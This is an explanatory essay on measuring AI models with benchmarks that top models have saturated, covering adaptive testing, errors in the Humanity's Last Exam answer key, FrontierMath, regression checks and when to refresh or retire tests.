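Each item in an adaptive test depends on the answers so far, and is usually harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one. The test soon settles on items that the test-taker gets right about half the time, which are the most informative under item response theory.

If every item separates strong from weak test-takers equally well (a = 1 in the formula for information), the standard error of the ability estimate is

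SE = 1 / √(nP(1 − P)),

where n is the number of items and P the chance of a right answer. To bring the standard error down to 0.3 on the log-odds scale, the makers need 45 items if P is 50% and 382 if it is 97%. An adaptive test would need slightly more than 45, because its first few items are poorly matched to the test-taker.

The makers must know each question's difficulty in advance, which requires many test-takers to have answered it. Stanford AIMS Lab has published answers from 19 models to 1,792 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The data include only 39% of the possible answers, or about seven models per question, so estimates of a single question's difficulty would be rough. It may also be hard to find sound Level I questions that the best models miss about half the time, because the syllabus is introductory.

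Adaptive testing cannot replace the random sample. A guarantee about a topic concerns the share of its questions that the model gets right. Adaptive testing chooses items for their difficulty and measures ability on a scale, so its results don't give that share directly.

Stopping early saves items without weakening the guarantee. If the rules allow three errors in a topic, the test of that topic can end at the fourth. A model with a true error rate of 5% would reach that point after 80 items on average, rather than answering all 773. The test makers could use a short adaptive test to find the topics where the model is probably weakest and test those first.

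### Results that would settle the question

The test's makers should publish how they will interpret each possible result before they test a model. Otherwise, supporters could dismiss a fall in scores as an effect of harder questions, and critics could attribute a good result to a clue nobody had looked for.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Errors within the limit in every topic and every form, including cases where the familiar rule fails | Mastery of the syllabus |
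| Near-perfect scores with options and familiar wording, but a clear fall in the other forms that people do not share | Learned test patterns |
| Similar scores in every form, but too many errors in one or two topics | Knowledge of part of the syllabus |
| Similar falls for people and models, frequent disputes over the key, or error counts too close to the limit | Still open |

Three percentage points would be a reasonable threshold for a "clear fall". With 2,990 items, the test could detect a much smaller one. If the result changed between two forms on 5% of the items, the standard error of the difference in scores would be about 0.4 points. Within one topic it would be about 1.3 points, so the makers should rely mainly on the whole-test score to judge whether a model has learned test patterns.

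A result that supports mastery would apply only to the model tested, the version of the curriculum used and the conditions of the test, including any access to textbooks.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Researchers usually replace a saturated exam with a harder one. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a prominent example, has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 academics and other experts. About 41% of the questions are mathematical and 24% are multiple-choice. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised the exam and described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which *Nature* published in January 2026.

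The organisers tested proposed questions on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, and generally rejected those the models could answer. GPT-4o then scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 8.0%. In the words of a University of Sydney commentary (2026), "The low scores were the point." This kind of filter would produce low scores on any syllabus. A model that could correctly answer 95% of a bank of CFA questions would score close to zero on an exam made up only of the questions it missed.

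Scores have since risen quickly. GPT-5 reached 25.3%, and Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%. In October 2026, the company adopted HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which it reported scores of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Because the questions differ, the increase from 55.5% to 68% does not measure progress.

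The harder exam separates the leading models again. The eight-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 is about 3.7 standard errors, even without pairing their answers by question. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half.

### Errors in the answers

Filtering for hard questions also concentrates errors in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 proposed questions, and a model can solve 90% of the other 980. It misses 98 sound questions and probably all 20 faulty ones. If the test makers keep only the 118 questions it missed, the share of faulty ones rises from 2% to 17%.

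HLE has a problem of about this size. Its organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. After auditing two samples of 200 questions, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. In an outside audit, the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. The organisers then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough. They argue that the number of reviewers explains much of the difference, because one expert may not know an old paper that supports the answer.

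In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The 1,143 include questions in which only the explanation was wrong, so this is not a count of wrong answers. Model scores on the text-only questions give a better estimate. Models gained 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer changed, and 8 to 12 points across all text-only questions. If the gains came only from the changed questions, those make up about a quarter of the text-only questions.

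The gains may be overstated because Zhai and colleagues used repeated attempts by leading models to find suspicious questions and, in some cases, to suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but focusing on questions where models disagree with the answer key tends to produce corrections in the models' favour.

### Obscure questions and professional knowledge

One HLE question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks which syllables in a verse of the Psalms are closed, based on recent research into how medieval scholars pronounced biblical Hebrew. The organisers' rules allow questions on trivia and local customs. A tax adviser who knows none of this may still have mastered tax law, so a model's score of 58% on the knowledge questions is very weak evidence of how well it knows a professional syllabus.

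Some of the questions don't test codified knowledge. The organisers included questions that draw on contributors' own experiments because they wanted to test knowledge that is hard to find in published sources. A model could miss such a question even if it had learned everything written on the subject.

HLE is better suited to its stated purpose of measuring expert-level performance on closed academic questions. Its organisers accept that a high score alone would not show that a model can do research on its own. A harder exam meant to test mastery should stay within the syllabus and make the rules harder to apply, for instance by combining two rules or changing the fact that a rule depends on.

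### FrontierMath Tier 4

Making an exam harder may also delay saturation by only a year or so. Models scored very low on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, when it launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 98%, and OpenAI describes the tier as saturated in its announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

In this case there is good evidence from outside the test that the ability is real. OpenAI reports that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and it cannot have memorised solutions that nobody had found. A professional syllabus has no such problems, because examiners need to know the answers already, so evidence of mastery has to come from new cases under known rules.

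### Continued uses of a saturated exam

A saturated exam can still serve as a minimum standard, which is close to its original purpose in licensing. A firm choosing a model to answer accounting questions could require a score of 95% on a basic exam before paying for tests on real files. The firm would have good reason to reject a model that failed, but it would learn little about how the passing models compare.

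The exam can also detect regressions, cases in which a new version of a model does worse than the old one, because a score near the ceiling still has plenty of room to fall. Suppose the old version makes 16 errors on 540 questions, and the new one corrects two of them but makes 12 new ones. The score falls only from 97.0% to 95.2%, but the paired comparison gives z = (12 − 2)/√14 = 2.7, which is hard to attribute to chance. The developer can then look at the 12 questions to see what went wrong.

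An exam that the best models have saturated may also distinguish well between small models. The nine models in the CFA study scored from 64% to 98% on the Level I mocks. A hospital that can run only small models on its own computers may care more about differences among the lower-scoring models than about a tie among the best.

Companies also sell cheaper versions of a model or let users limit how long it reasons. Artificial Analysis paid $10.04 per task to run Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting and $0.98 at its lowest, and the model's score on the company's index fell from 58 to 35. Someone who needs only textbook knowledge could use a saturated exam to check whether the cheap setting loses marks there too. If two settings got the same score on 540 questions, with one right and the other wrong on 4% of them, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 1.7 points,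 so the user could rule out a larger loss on similar questions.

These uses work best with questions the models weren't trained on, because a cheaper version of a model might reproduce leaked answers even if it has lost some of the original's ability to apply the rules.

### Refreshing, rescoring and retiring tests

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers refresh their benchmarks regularly, publish margins of error with the scores, and decide at the design stage when to revise or retire each benchmark. Of these steps, refreshing deals with leakage most directly. HLE's organisers plan to do this through HLE-Rolling, a version they will correct and extend over time.

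A new set of questions may be harder or easier than the old one. Test makers can adjust for this by keeping some private questions in both versions. If a model scores the same as before on the shared questions but five points lower on the new questions than on the ones they replaced, the new ones are probably harder. The method fails if the shared questions leak, so the makers must gradually replace those too.

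AI could make refreshing exams much cheaper. In *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) had a language model write practical exams for business, management and computing jobs, along with the answer keys and marking programs. They could test only 149 of 2,058 work tasks (7%) because they limited the exams to text and allowed no tools. One check required the answer key to earn full marks from the marking program. This catches inconsistencies between the two but misses a mistake that appears in both. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler acknowledge that considerable validation remains. For a mastery test, a model could draft new versions of an item, but people would still have to check the key.

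Test makers can rescore an existing exam by giving credit only when a model gets every variant of a question right. This separates models with similar ordinary scores and matches the definition of mastery more closely. Dropping the questions that every leading model solves also spreads out the scores, but it makes them harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis removed 30 of the 70 physics questions in the CritPt test because seven models had solved them in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40, which would be equivalent to 84% on the full test if it also solved the other 30.

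Changing a whole collection of tests can have a larger effect. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model was 3 points on the previous version of the company's index and 12 on the new version, which replaced several tests. Scores on the older tests may have been too close to the maximum to show a real difference, or the new tests may measure abilities in which open models are weaker. Publishing both versions for a while would help readers tell a change in the models from a change in the tests.

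Retiring a test makes sense when its main purpose is to rank the leading models and it no longer can. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original HLE, MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025 as legacy evaluations. But a test may remain useful for regression checks and small models for years after the top models tie, and retiring it as soon as they do would end those uses too. Test makers could set a separate end date for each use and publish all the questions and answers after the last date. Outside experts could then check the answer key and correct the old scores, but later models' scores on those questions should not count as evidence of mastery.
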